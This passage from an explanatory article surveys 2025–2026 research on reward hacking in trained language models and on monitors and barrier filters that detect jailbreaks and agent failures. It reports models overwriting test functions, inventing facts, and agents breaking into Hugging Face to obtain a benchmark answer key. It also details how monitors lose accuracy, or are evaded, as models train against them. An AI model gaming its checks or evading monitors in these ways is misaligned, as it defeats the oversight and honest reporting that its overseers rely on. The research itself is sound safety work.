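Heath trained two simple classifiers on recorded games. One estimated the probability that a move would lead to the intended behaviour, and the other estimated the probability that it would lead to the hack. Each move's approval was the first probability minus the second. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under ideal approval.

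The agent had hardly learned to play. It averaged −0.363 points by the designers' scoring, while an agent that never put a box in the hole would get −0.5. The run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. Heath ran most settings only once. Heath notes that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. An ordinary agent trained so briefly might not have learned the hack either.

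The comparison between ordinary training and MONA is also not fully independent evidence. Heath reran the simpler, table-based version of the experiment, but the figures of 91.5% and 0% come from the original team's data. It therefore remains unknown whether MONA still prevents hacking when its approval is learned. Finding out would require training such agents several times, each for long enough to master the game, and then checking which behaviour they had learned.

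### Penalising hacks during training

A more common approach keeps the long horizon and adds a monitor that lowers the reward when it detects a hack. Wong, Engels and Nanda studied this approach in November 2026 in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, using Qwen3-4B, a small open language model. In their main task, the model solves programming problems but can also replace the function that tests its answer. Without a monitor, it learned to replace the function in all ten training runs.

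The experiments used two kinds of monitor: a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations) and a larger language model that judged the written answer. Most runs still ended in hacking when either monitor was used as a simple penalty.

Artificial monitors that made as many errors or more, but made them at random, worked as well or better. The rewards help explain how accurate a monitor has to be. Passing the tests earns 3 points and code that compiles earns 0.5, so an undetected hack earns 3.5. If a monitor is right 90% of the time and takes away 3 points whenever it flags an answer, a hack earns 3.5 − 2.7 = 0.8 on average. An honest attempt succeeds about 35% of the time, so it earns 1.05 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 1.25, where 0.3 is the average penalty from false alarms. By this arithmetic, an honest attempt earns more than a hack whenever the monitor is right more than 82.5%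 of the time.

This calculation assumes that the monitor stays equally accurate throughout training, but the real monitors became less accurate because their errors followed patterns that the model could learn. For example, the share of hacks with a block of explanation after the code was 5% without a monitor and 29% with the judge. The judge's accuracy fell by 43% in the three runs the researchers examined. The accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34% in the same runs, so a new judge may share many of the old one's weaknesses.

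Accuracy before training was therefore a poor guide to how well a judge would work. All four judges scored similarly on a fixed set of examples, but the more capable ones tended to lose less accuracy during training. Go and chess showed the same difference between a fixed test and an active search for errors.

Small or rare penalties failed to prevent the hack. Large penalties suppressed it more often but could dominate the reward, in which case the model learned to satisfy the monitor instead of solving the problems. In the strongest setting, which doubled the penalty and scaled it with the monitor's score, 40% of runs ended with a model that gave only wrong answers.

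On an easier set of problems, honest attempts succeeded more often, and only 60% of unmonitored runs learned to hack. Dropping flagged answers from training, instead of penalising them, stopped the model from shifting its internal activations to avoid detection by the probe. However, some runs still found hacks that the probe had missed from the start.

In a second task, the model wrote short biographies and could raise its score by inventing facts. Combining easier problems with a stronger judge that had a lower threshold suppressed the hacking completely, cutting its rate by 86 percentage points. The best version with a probe cut the rate by only 9 points. Wong and colleagues conclude that better monitors can't replace careful design of the training task.

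Each of their hacks fit into a single response, so the input to these monitors contained all the evidence needed to detect it. A monitor for multi-step hacks would also have to connect an early step with a later one, which the test rater in the MONA experiment failed to do. With long-horizon training, an agent could also learn early actions that make a later hack harder to detect. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

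The two approaches address different weaknesses, so a developer could combine them. MONA would remove the reward for preparing a hack over many steps, and a monitor would check each step for hacks. Wong and colleagues didn't test this combination, and their results suggest that its success would still depend on how well the monitor withstands training.

### Multi-step hacks in long-running agents

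The experiments on MONA used small tasks built to produce a hack. Longer software tasks are more realistic, but their results are harder to interpret. *SpecBench* (2026) measured reward hacking by coding agents as a gap in percentage points and found that the gap grew with program size. The largest gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines of code and 100 points for tasks over 25,000 lines. More capable models had smaller gaps on average, but some hacking remained.

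*SpecBench* attributes the growth mainly to the larger number of parts that have to work together. But a bigger program also has more places for a single shortcut, so the trend doesn't show that hacks needed more steps.

*SWE-Marathon* (2026) comes closer. Its agents work for hours on very large software tasks, and some of their attempts to exploit the scoring took more than 30 or 40 steps. In an audit of 20 tasks, 15 had at least one run with an attempted hack and 10 had a run that reached an exploit, but no exploit earned any reward. The attempts used between 5% and 45% as many tokens as honest work on the same task, so training on such tasks could strongly favor hacking if the attempts began to succeed.

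A long attempt isn't necessarily a multi-step hack, because an agent might spend 39 steps looking around and then use a loophole that needs only one. Auditors could check this by replaying the exploit with steps removed. If one action alone still produces the wrong score, the hack was single-step.

Wang and colleagues treat tampering with tests, tools and logs as the most advanced of four levels of reward hacking. They classify hacks by which part of the system the agent exploits, so their levels don't separate hacks that take one action from those that take several. Rewriting a test file can take one action, while preparing a build process so that it later produces a false result takes several. Research on this difference has barely begun. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists exploiting rewards through a series of intermediate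 actions as a subject for future work.

The clearest case from a frontier model is a 2026 incident that Wong and colleagues cite. Agents running on an internal OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answer key for a cybersecurity benchmark. Breaking in would not have raised the score by itself, but the agents had to do it to get the answers, so the plan fits the definition of a multi-step hack. Wong and colleagues mention reward hacking only as a suggested explanation, and the incident alone doesn't show that training had rewarded similar behaviour.

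It also differs from the camera game in whether checking each step could catch the hack. The definition of a multi-step hack requires the steps to depend on each other, but it doesn't require each one to look harmless. Breaking into another company's systems is a violation whatever comes next, so a per-step check with access to the agent's actions could in principle have stopped it. In the camera game, the same check would not flag pushing a box into the bottom row.

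## Raising an alarm before the failure point, 2025 to 2026

A monitor can stop an agent that breaks into another company's systems because the break-in is itself a violation. If every step looks acceptable, the monitor has to assess the agent's history and raise an alarm before the failure point. By 2026, researchers had begun to measure how early monitors raise such alarms. Their monitors gave some warning in the settings they were tuned for, and much less in others.

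### Why accuracy on finished conversations isn't enough

*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier, trained at the security company Zscaler, that summarises each turn separately and then looks for patterns across turns, such as escalation. On 14,038 conversations, the classifier recognised 92.1% of the jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.8% of the harmless conversations. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the other systems tested, recognised 78.3% and wrongly flagged 5.8%.

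These figures don't measure early warning. A conversation in the training data counts as a jailbreak if any of the model's replies contains harmful content, and the classifier reads every reply except the last. It can therefore get full credit for flagging a conversation ten turns after the harmful answer.

Detection lead measures what is missing:

lead = turn of the failure point − turn of the first alarm

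Suppose a model gives a harmful answer at turn 6. A monitor that raises its alarm at turn 4 has a lead of 2 turns, and one that raises it at turn 8 has a lead of −2. In a test on finished conversations, both count as correct.

A lead is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, because a monitor that flags every conversation at turn 1 has the longest possible lead. A positive lead may also be too short to prevent the loss. In KataGo's lost games, the program's estimate often collapsed before the capture but after its last chance to win.

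### How SafeDream decides when to raise an alarm

*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduced detection lead as a measure for jailbreak monitors. Its monitor runs beside a language model and reads the model's activations after each user message, before the model replies. It compresses 3,584 activation values into 69 numbers. Five of these measure how far the activations point in directions that earlier research had linked to refusal, and the monitor learns in training how to compute the other 64. A small network then turns the 69 numbers into a risk score between 0 and 1.

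One risk score is weak evidence, so SafeDream combines the scores using a cumulative sum (CUSUM). It converts each score r into log-odds, log(r / (1 − r)), subtracts the average log-odds for harmless conversations and adds the result to a running total that can't fall below zero. The table shows an invented example in which the harmless average is −2 and the alarm threshold is 5.

| Turn | Risk score | Log-odds | Added to the total | Running total |
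|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | −2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 0.30 | −0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 6.0 |

The alarm comes at turn 4, although a check that flags single scores above 0.8 would have found nothing.

SafeDream can also raise an alarm earlier, when the total is high but still below the threshold, as at turn 3. It then simulates how the conversation might continue. It runs 16 simulations of three turns each, eight with messages drawn at random from known attacks and eight with messages from harmless conversations. A second small network predicts how the 69 numbers would change, without generating any text. If the attack messages push the running total much higher than the harmless ones do, the monitor raises the alarm at once.

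The simulation estimates how easily an attacker could exploit the conversation from this point. It adds no evidence that this user is an attacker, so an innocent user can also trigger an alarm if their conversation has reached a vulnerable state. The comparison with harmless continuations is still essential, because false alarms rose from 7.9% to 25.6% when Yan and colleagues simulated only attacks.

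Subtracting only the harmless average could cause false alarms in long conversations. A CUSUM normally subtracts an extra allowance as well, which pulls the total back to zero. Without it, chance alone will eventually carry a harmless conversation's total over the threshold. This matters little in the study's main dataset, where conversations last about five turns, but it could matter after a hundred turns.

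### What a lead of one turn is worth

Yan and colleagues compared SafeDream with five guards that judge each turn separately and with three versions of the model retrained to resist attacks. They counted a refusal by a retrained model as an alarm. The table gives the range of average results across three collections of attacks.

| Monitor | Detection lead (turns) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDream | 1.06 to 1.20 | 6.6% to 8.0% |
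| Three retrained models | 0.23 to 0.55 | 4.2% to 9.4% |
| Five per-turn guards | −0.89 to −0.07 | 11.5% to 23.8% |

All five per-turn guards had negative leads on all three collections. Part of the gap comes from when each monitor runs. SafeDream checks a message before the model answers it, so even an alarm with a lead of zero would prevent the harmful reply. WildGuard, one of the five guards, judged replies the model had already written, so its alarm at the same turn would come too late to prevent the reply.

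The lead also depends heavily on the definition of harm. Three classifiers judged every reply, and the failure point was the first reply that at least two of them flagged. By that definition, SafeDream's lead on the main collection was 1.11 turns. If all three must agree, the lead becomes 1.54 turns. If one flag is enough, the failure point comes earlier and the lead becomes −1.53 turns, which means the alarm comes after the failure point. SafeDream stayed ahead of the other monitors in the comparison under every definition, but the one-flag definition may be the right one when an attack spreads harm over several mild answers.

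An average lead can also hide missed attacks. SafeDream missed about 11% of the attacks in the main collection, and the published formula doesn't define a lead for an attack that never triggers an alarm.

Removing the simulations cut the lead to 0.53 turns. Removing the CUSUM, which accumulates evidence, lengthened the lead to 1.49 turns but also raised the false alarm rate to 13.8%. The CUSUM therefore shortens the warning by about 0.4 turns and prevents more than two fifths of the false alarms.

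In another test, shuffling the turns of conversations cut SafeDream's AUROC from 0.908 to 0.633. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The drop suggests that much of the evidence lies in the order of the turns. But shuffling also cut the AUROC of a simpler network that processes each turn independently, from 0.517 to 0.410. Order alone shouldn't affect such a network, so the shuffling probably changed something else too.

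All of these results come from one 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Using SafeDream with another model requires new training and access to that model's activations. The harmless conversations were also unusually clean. GPT-4o wrote them on the same topics as the attacks, and the researchers replaced any conversation that a classifier flagged.

### Weighing two readings of the same history

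A model can also do the monitoring itself. *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write a short assessment of the conversation before each reply. The model lists signs of manipulation, then makes the best case that the user means well and the best case that the user is leading it towards harm. It scores each case from 1 to 10 and rates the conversation's overall risk from 1 to 5. It answers normally at 1 or 2, answers with limits at 3, and refuses at 4 or 5.

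Writing out both readings should keep the model from settling on one too soon. Someone who asks a series of questions about overdoses may be planning harm or may be a nurse. A model that considers only one of these readings will either refuse the nurse or help someone planning harm.

The model first learned to imitate assessments written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Reinforcement learning then rewarded accurate risk scores, with a larger penalty for underestimating the risk by one point than for overestimating it by one.

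Each of seven automated attack methods was then tried on 120 harmful aims. On average, they succeeded 74.9% of the time against the original model, 14.5% against TRACE and 31.4% against STAIR, the best competing defence. Two methods absent from TRACE's training data succeeded 20.0% and 19.2% of the time, down from 80.8% and 48.3%. The same training reduced the average success rate against another model, Qwen3-8B, from 77.0% to 13.8%.

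Results against a single attack method would have been a poor guide to how well a filter works. A competing filter, which uses a barrier function to try to keep a conversation within a safe region, held two methods to a 7.5% success rate but let another succeed 87.4% of the time.

TRACE's added suspicion barely affected how often it answered harmless requests. On two sets of harmless prompts that sound sensitive, it gave a full answer 93.3% of the time, compared with 93.0% for the original model and 53.1% for STAIR. Both sets consist of single prompts, so they don't show how often TRACE refuses a harmless user late in a long, sensitive conversation, where misreading the history would do the most damage. The clearer drawback is added computation, since the model writes about 250 extra tokens per turn in ordinary conversations and about 520 during attacks.

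Against an attack that uses single prompts, TRACE cut the success rate within ten attempts from 90.8% to 38.3%, so some of its benefit must come from thinking before answering rather than from reading the history. Running TRACE with only the latest message visible would separate the two effects.

The model refused more often as attacks went on. It allowed a normal answer at 97% of first turns and refused at 76% of seventh turns, and it almost never reported signs of manipulation in ordinary conversations. These percentages don't measure how far ahead of the harm the model refused, because they don't relate each refusal to the turn at which the harm would have happened.

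### Surprise in an agent's actions

An agent's record also includes the tools it called, the time each call took and the errors it met. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, used this record to build a monitor that needs no examples of failure and no second language model. The monitor scores a step in about 0.2 milliseconds.

The monitor describes each step with at least 43 numbers in three groups: what the agent wrote, how uncertain the model was about its words, and what action it took. A network trained only on healthy runs predicts the next step's numbers from the steps so far. Surprise is the prediction error relative to the usual error in healthy runs. The monitor keeps a separate CUSUM of surprise for each group, because a change in the four uncertainty numbers would disappear in an average over all the numbers. It raises an alarm when the largest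 of the three totals passes a threshold.

Dubey collected 2,823 runs by agents with real or simulated tools and deliberately caused failures in many of them. Across nine collections, the monitor caught 48% to 100% of the agents that got stuck in a loop. In four of the five collections that included sudden changes of goal, it caught 66% to 86% of those changes. It caught at most 20% of cases where the agent received the wrong document, because the agent kept behaving normally with bad information.

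Every surprise-based monitor that Dubey tested missed slow goal drift, the failure most like steering. The monitors' predictions start from the agent's latest steps, which probably explains the misses. If the agent moves away from its task a little at a time, the predictions move with it and the surprise stays small. The network detector whose baseline followed the traffic had the same weakness.

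The study's average lead of 4.6 steps comes from a simulation in which Dubey wrote the telemetry directly, so it doesn't show what a deployed monitor would achieve. Real failures may leave less time. In an outside collection of 771 failed runs, 61% ended within three steps of going wrong, and the monitor caught none of these. It caught 51% of the runs that lasted at least nine steps after going wrong, but there were only 53 of them. Overall, it caught 4.8% of the failed runs, with a threshold meant to allow false alarms in 5% of healthy runs.

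Simple checks did better than the surprise monitor where a rule could define the error. Recomputing a total from the tool results caught 60% of failures in one set of runs, with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs. On the same runs, the monitor caught 54% and raised 11 false alarms.

An alarm after the failure can still help if the agent's work can be undone, which is not the case for an email it has already sent. Dubey returned the runs flagged by these checks to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts, told the agent which check had failed and let it continue. This rescued 45% of the failed runs, compared with 16% when the agent simply tried again from the same step.

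### Monitors that fail in a new setting

A monitor needs a baseline for normal behaviour, which differs between models and between groups of users. When Dubey moved the surprise monitor to another model and kept the same thresholds, tasks and tools, its AUROC was 0.527, barely better than chance, and it raised false alarms in 75% of healthy runs. Recalibrating it on healthy runs of the new model raised its AUROC to 0.885.

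A change of users can do as much damage. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) tested GradSafe, a detector designed for single prompts. GradSafe pairs a prompt with a reply that begins "Sure" and calculates how the model's parameters would have to change to make that reply more likely. These changes tend to point in a similar direction for harmful prompts, so the detector measures how closely a new prompt's changes match that direction. Sheta and colleagues applied it to every group of consecutive user messages and kept the highest score.

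On groups of three messages, the detector separated 537 human-written attacks from 183 harmless AI-written conversations with an AUROC of 0.98. With 2,000 real conversations as the harmless set instead, the AUROC fell to 0.76. A threshold that flagged 8.7% of the AI-written conversations flagged 90.9% of the real ones. Real users ask ambiguous questions, play roles and discuss upsetting subjects, and some of the real conversations contained jailbreak attempts.

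SafeDream's false-alarm rate may have the same weakness, since an AI also wrote the harmless conversations used to measure it. Each one matched an attack in topic and approximate length, which made them harder to tell from attacks than Sheta and colleagues' artificial set, which covered subjects such as cooking and travel. But the 8% rate on these conversations doesn't show how often SafeDream would interrupt real users.

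On this model, GradSafe's AUROC fell from 0.81 when it scored each message separately to 0.74 when it scored all the user's messages together, apparently because harmless messages diluted the signal. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the full history worked best, but no setting exceeded 0.59.

Gradual attacks were the hardest to detect. Sheta and colleagues ran Crescendo against the model and used the detector to score the 149 conversations in which it succeeded. The AUROC was 0.50 for single messages and 0.31 for groups of three, where successful attacks usually scored lower than ordinary conversations. The user's messages were polite and formal, and the harmful content appeared in the model's replies, which the detector does not process.

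*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) examines how models' accuracy declined over long conversations with no attacker involved. The models tracked things such as budgets and warehouse stock over 100 turns and answered a question at each turn. When they had to rely on the full conversation, their accuracy fell from about 60% to about 10% within twenty turns.

The usual signs of quality barely reflected this decline. As GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% to 8%, the similarity between its repeated answers rose from 0.94 to 0.98. A model that has accepted a wrong total can still reason from it consistently. The decline also started at the first turn, so a detector had no period of normal performance to learn from.

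Şenol then prevented the collapse by giving the models a correct summary of the situation at every turn, and made the questions harder at scheduled points. A CUSUM rule developed on GPT-4o-mini detected 6 of 18 increases in difficulty on Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 on Gemma 3 12B, even though it was allowed 33 turns for each detection. The rule also used information about which answers were correct, which a deployed monitor would not have.

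The rule's design caused part of this failure. It averaged 20 answers and ignored the first 20 averages, so it couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40, and some changes came at turn 34. A later version without this restriction caught 14 of 18 changes on Llama-3 70B, but it also raised false alarms in 3 of 12 unchanged dialogues. That version had raised no false alarms on GPT-4o-mini, the model on which Şenol had set its threshold.

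### Alarms that come too late

A single conversation may contain too little evidence for any threshold to work well. Şenol calculated how large a decline a monitor could detect by averaging the last 20 answers from a model that normally answers 80% of questions correctly. If the monitor checks once and has a 5% chance of a false alarm, it has an 80% chance of detecting a decline only when accuracy falls by at least 24 percentage points. If it checks after each of 67 turns with the same overall chance of a false alarm, accuracy has to fall by 38 points. The scheduled changes in the study lowered accuracy by only 10 to 30 points.

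Combining six conversations reduces the 38 points to 15, but only if all six go wrong at the same time. That may happen when an update damages a model. Combining conversations doesn't help against an attacker who steers one conversation, unless others use the same method.

In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) looked for such shared methods by testing whether a stream of attack prompts came from a new kind of attack. A detector that used the whole stream recognised 65% of new kinds, while one that used only the latest twelve prompts recognised 46%. The advantage of using fewer prompts is that old ones soon stop affecting the result. Both detectors rely on something else to separate the attacks from ordinary traffic first.

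Strict control of false alarms can also delay an alarm. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however the data change. The monitor estimates a model's average error rate since deployment from a few answers checked against the truth and many that another AI has labelled. It raises an alarm only when even a cautiously low estimate of that rate exceeds the allowed limit.

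In a test with a question-answering model, the questions became harder at step 200. The true average error rate crossed the limit at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 500, roughly 220 steps later. A version that used only the checked answers took about 30 steps longer.

The average caused some of the delay. At step 280, the harder questions made up only 29% of the history, so 200 good steps still hid much of the damage. A CUSUM without a floor at zero has the same flaw. Zhang and colleagues chose the average because they wanted to detect lasting decline. A company deciding whether to retrain a model may accept such a delay, but an alarm 220 steps late is of no use in a conversation that lasts ten turns.

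### Attackers who adapt

Many automated attackers adjust each message to the model's last reply. TRACE's evaluation ran attackers of this kind against the defended model, where they could respond to its refusals. Six of the seven attack methods needed at least five times as much effort per success as they did against the original model.

An attacker who also knows how the monitor works is more dangerous. Miah and colleagues warn that someone familiar with TRACE's assessment format could try to manipulate it or avoid the signs it looks for, and leave this problem open. Sheta and colleagues explicitly excluded attackers who optimise against their detector, but Crescendo got past it without doing so.

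SafeDream and the Zscaler classifier had an easier test, because the researchers scored them on existing attacks that couldn't change in response to an alarm. The failures in Dubey's main tests were injected or accidental. Şenol studied harder questions rather than opponents, as did Zhang and colleagues.

Results from other fields suggest that this difference matters. In Go, retraining the ring attack restored most of its success against a defended KataGo, and judges of reward hacking became less accurate when a model trained against them. An attacker who learned to avoid SafeDream's alarm would have to keep the running total of risk scores low. In the simulated chemical reactor, a similar limit also restricted the physical damage, but SafeDream's risk scores have no such physical link to the harm in a reply.

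### False alarms when attacks are rare

Hu and colleagues tested their classifier on a set of conversations in which 41.7% were attacks. It caught 92.1% of the attacks and flagged 2.8% of the harmless conversations, so almost 96% of its alarms were correct. Real users attack far less often. The table applies the same two rates to a million conversations.

| Share of attacks | Attacks caught | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
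|---|---|---|---|
| 41.7% (test set) | 384,057 | 16,324 | 95.9% |
| 1% | 9,210 | 27,720 | 24.9% |
| 0.1% | 921 | 27,972 | 3.2% |
| 0.01% | 92 | 27,997 | 0.3% |

If one conversation in a thousand is an attack, about 30 of every 31 alarms are false. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%, a thirtieth of its present level, while the share of attacks caught stayed the same.

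In Dubey's tests, a language model acting as judge caught 55% of agent failures and wrongly flagged 5% of healthy runs. If a second check of the flagged conversations had those rates, it would still flag about 505 of the 921 attacks and 1,455 of the 27,972 false alarms. The share of correct alarms would then be 26%, but nearly half the attacks that the first monitor caught would get through. The calculation also assumes that the two monitors make unrelated errors, which is optimistic if the same unusual conversations confuse both.

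Earlier warning increases false alarms because the monitor has to act on less evidence. When Yan and colleagues removed the CUSUM from SafeDream, warnings came 0.38 turns earlier, but the false alarm rate rose from 7.9% to 13.8%. With one attack per thousand conversations, that would mean about 59,000 more false alarms per million conversations. A provider could accept these if an alarm only led to a more careful answer, like TRACE's middle option, but could hardly do so if each alarm ended the conversation.

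## Blocking steps toward states with no safe way back, 2025 to 2026

An alarm needs evidence that something is going wrong, which in a short conversation may come too late or not at all. Control engineers, who keep aircraft and chemical plants within safe limits, often instead determine from which states a system can still avoid failure, and block any step that would take it out of those states. They can do this without knowing whether an opponent, a fault or bad luck caused the step. Since 2025, several groups have built filters that apply this method to language models and agents. The filters stop many known attacks, but they rely on learned estimates of safety, which can be wrong like any other evaluator's.

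### Safe sets and barrier functions

A car five metres from a wall at 100 km/h can no longer brake in time to avoid hitting it. A useful safe set therefore excludes such states as well as the crash. It contains only states from which some policy can avoid failure permanently, so failure is unavoidable once the system leaves the set. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) gives the standard term for the property engineers want in such a set, forward invariance, which means that every trajectory that starts inside the set stays inside.

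A barrier function h turns this aim into a test for single steps. It assigns each state a number, with h(s) ≥ 0 inside the safe set and h(s) < 0 outside. The controller allows a step only if

h(s_{t+1}) ≥ (1 − α) h(s_t), with 0 < α ≤ 1

The constant α sets how much of the remaining margin one step may use. With α = 1, the next state only has to be inside the safe set, while α = 0.25 requires each step to preserve at least three quarters of the current margin. After t steps that pass the test, the margin h is at least (1 − α)^t times its starting value, so it never falls below zero. The guarantee also requires every safe state to have at least one step that passes, such as standing still.

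The earlier example of an agent on states 0 to 20 shows the effect. The point of no return was state 12, two steps before the buyer's payment at 14, so the safe set is states 0 to 12. A barrier function for this set is h(s) = 12 − s. The agent tries to move up by 1 at each step, and α = 0.25.

| State | h now | h after moving up | Lowest h allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 11 | 9 | Allowed |
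| 4 | 8 | 7 | 6 | Allowed |
| 8 | 4 | 3 | 3 | Allowed |
| 9 | 3 | 2 | 2.25 | Blocked |

Every move lowers h by exactly 1, so a check on the size of each step would treat them all alike. The barrier blocks the move from 9 to 10 because of where it starts. The barrier is also too strict here, since the true value peaks at state 10, which the agent never reaches. With α = 0.5 the agent could go on to 11, and with α = 1 it could go on to 12, at the edge.

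An agent that can take smaller steps will gradually approach the boundary even with a low α. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (2026) measured this in a simplified text generator whose mathematical assumptions could all be checked. With an ordinary barrier, the median closest approach to the boundary was 0.080. A stricter design kept a median distance of 0.340 but needed much larger corrections. The generator did not cross the boundary under either design, but a small error in the boundary's location would matter far more with the ordinary barrier.

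### A barrier for conversations

In a conversation, the user chooses many of the steps, so a safe state is one from which no plausible next message obtains a harmful answer. Hu, Robey and Liu (2025), in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, tried to learn a barrier that keeps the conversation in such states.

An existing language tool converts each message into a list of numbers representing its meaning. One network uses these numbers to update a summary of the conversation, and another predicts the chatbot's reply in the same numerical form. A third network, the safety predictor, estimates how a judge would score the coming reply from 1 to 5, where 5 counts as a jailbreak. It subtracts the probability of the most likely safe score from the probability of a 5. A negative result means the reply is predicted to be safe, the reverse of the usual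 sign convention. The filter blocks the message before the chatbot sees it if the result plus a margin η is zero or more.

By the accompanying theorem, a conversation stays safe if, at every turn, the predictor's result stays below −η for every reasonable message the user could send now and every message that could follow it. The working filter scores only the message that arrived. To apply the theorem to the filter, Hu and colleagues assume that the attack messages in their data are the worst a user could send.

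They trained the filter on conversations between four attack methods and GPT-3.5-turbo, then placed it in front of other models without retraining it. The table shows success rates before and after.

| Model | ActorAttack | Crescendo | Opposite-day | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.0% → 3.5% | 56.5% → 26.0% | 72.5% → 32.5% | 0.4% → 2.6% |
| GPT-5 | 35.5% → 4.0% | 35.0% → 15.0% | 32.5% → 10.5% | 5.2% → 12.2% |
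| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.0% → 11.0% | 37.0% → 30.0% | 25.0% → 13.5% | 3.5% → 7.4% |

The last column understates how much the filter reduces the models' usefulness. The GPT-4o results use η = 0.001, and at that setting GPT-4o's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, fell from 87.0% to 62.7%. A blocked question counted as wrong, so the filter must have blocked about 28% of the questions that GPT-4o would have answered correctly. All five models tested this way lost between 28% and 30% of their correct answers, which suggests that the filter caused the drop. With η = 0, the filter blocked only about 2% of those questions, but Crescendo still succeeded 48.5% of the time. Hu and colleagues recommend η = 0.0005.

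Such tiny changes matter because many messages score just below zero. In one of the paper's examples, a conversation about heist films, the score was −0.62 at the second turn, about −0.001 at the third and fourth, −0.22 at the fifth and 0.0002 when the user finally asked for a plan. A good barrier function shrinks as the boundary gets closer, but this one fluctuates, so it is a poor guide to how far away the boundary is.

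The paper also tests an attacker who knows the filter. For each turn, the attacker drew three candidate messages and sent the one the filter rated most dangerous. Crescendo's success rate against the defended GPT-3.5-turbo rose only from 43.0% to 43.5%. But an attacker trying to get past a filter would send the message it rated least dangerous, so this result is weak evidence about evasion.

This is also the barrier filter that did well against two attacks and badly against another in the TRACE comparison of August 2026. Miah and colleagues found that the seven attack methods succeeded against it 50.6% of the time on average, about two thirds of the rate without a defence. Whether the filter had been trained on an attack doesn't explain the uneven results. It was trained on Crescendo, which still succeeded 60.0% of the time, but not on ICON, one of the two methods it mostly stopped. The comparison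 used η = 0, the most lenient setting, so a stricter filter would probably have blocked more attacks and more exam questions.

### Correcting an action instead of refusing

Blocking a message usually leaves a conversation no worse than before. An agent that controls a moving car has no such option, because doing nothing can cause the crash. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, therefore combine a monitor with a fallback policy that supplies a safer action. They start from a margin ℓ(s), which measures the distance to failure, such as the gap to the nearest obstacle or the money left in a shopping budget. The safety value of a state is

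V(s) = max over policies of the smallest ℓ reached from now on

V(s) is how far from failure the agent can stay, starting from state s, if it acts as well as possible. States with V(s) ≥ 0 form the largest possible safe set. The same calculation can rate each proposed action, so the filter allows an action if its value is positive and otherwise substitutes the action with the highest value.

Nobody can compute V exactly for an agent that reads text, so the researchers trained a small language model to estimate it by trial and error in a simulator. The resulting filter, ReGuard, steered a simulated car to its goal in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A version with access to the exact state of the road succeeded in 85.2%. GPT-5, with minimal reasoning and no training for the task, succeeded in 39.5%.

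Another experiment shows why the monitor has to predict failures more than one step ahead. The researchers trained a monitor to predict whether the next action would cause an immediate failure, and paired it with a fallback policy that reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it drove the whole way. The combination hardly improved on the unprotected agents, because by the time a crash was one step away, the fallback policy often couldn't prevent it.

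ReGuard makes a similar but milder error. When a proposed action led to failure despite ReGuard's later corrections, the monitor detected this only 56% of the time and overestimated its own ability to recover in the other 44% of cases. Its shopping test adds little because it used only eight starting carts. ReGuard kept seven of them within a $50 budget, as did GPT-4o without special training.

*Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applies barriers within a single answer. Its method, BarrierSteer, treats the model's internal activations as the state and each new token as a step. Small networks learn to separate activations recorded during safe answers from those recorded during unsafe ones. When the current activations fall on the unsafe side, a formula gives the smallest change that satisfies the barrier condition, and generation continues from the changed activations. Each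 correction takes 2.4 milliseconds, compared with 191 for an earlier method that finds corrections by searching.

| Model | Nine fixed attacks, before → after | Adaptive attack, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% → 0.0% | 70% → 53% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74% → 20% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72% → 2% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62% → 25% |

The adaptive attack optimises its prompts against the defended model. On Gemma, a defence that stopped every fixed attack failed about half the time against the adaptive one, and results varied widely between training runs. BarrierSteer acts only after the activations have left the learned safe set, and a larger α forces them back faster. On Qwen2-1.5B, raising α from 0.01 to 1 cut the adaptive attack's success rate to 2.7%, but the model refused 77% of harmless prompts, up from 29%. Even at 0.01, the model's score on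 school mathematics problems fell from 24.9% to 13.0%. The attacks use single prompts, so the study doesn't show whether BarrierSteer would stop a conversation that escalates over many turns.

### When the barrier itself is wrong

A learned barrier is itself an evaluator with its own error region. Suppose the designers of the number example had estimated the barrier as ĥ(s) = 14 − s, which is too high by 2 everywhere. With α = 1, the agent would pass the test at every step and reach state 14, where the buyer pays. The proof still holds for ĥ, but the payment depends on the true state.

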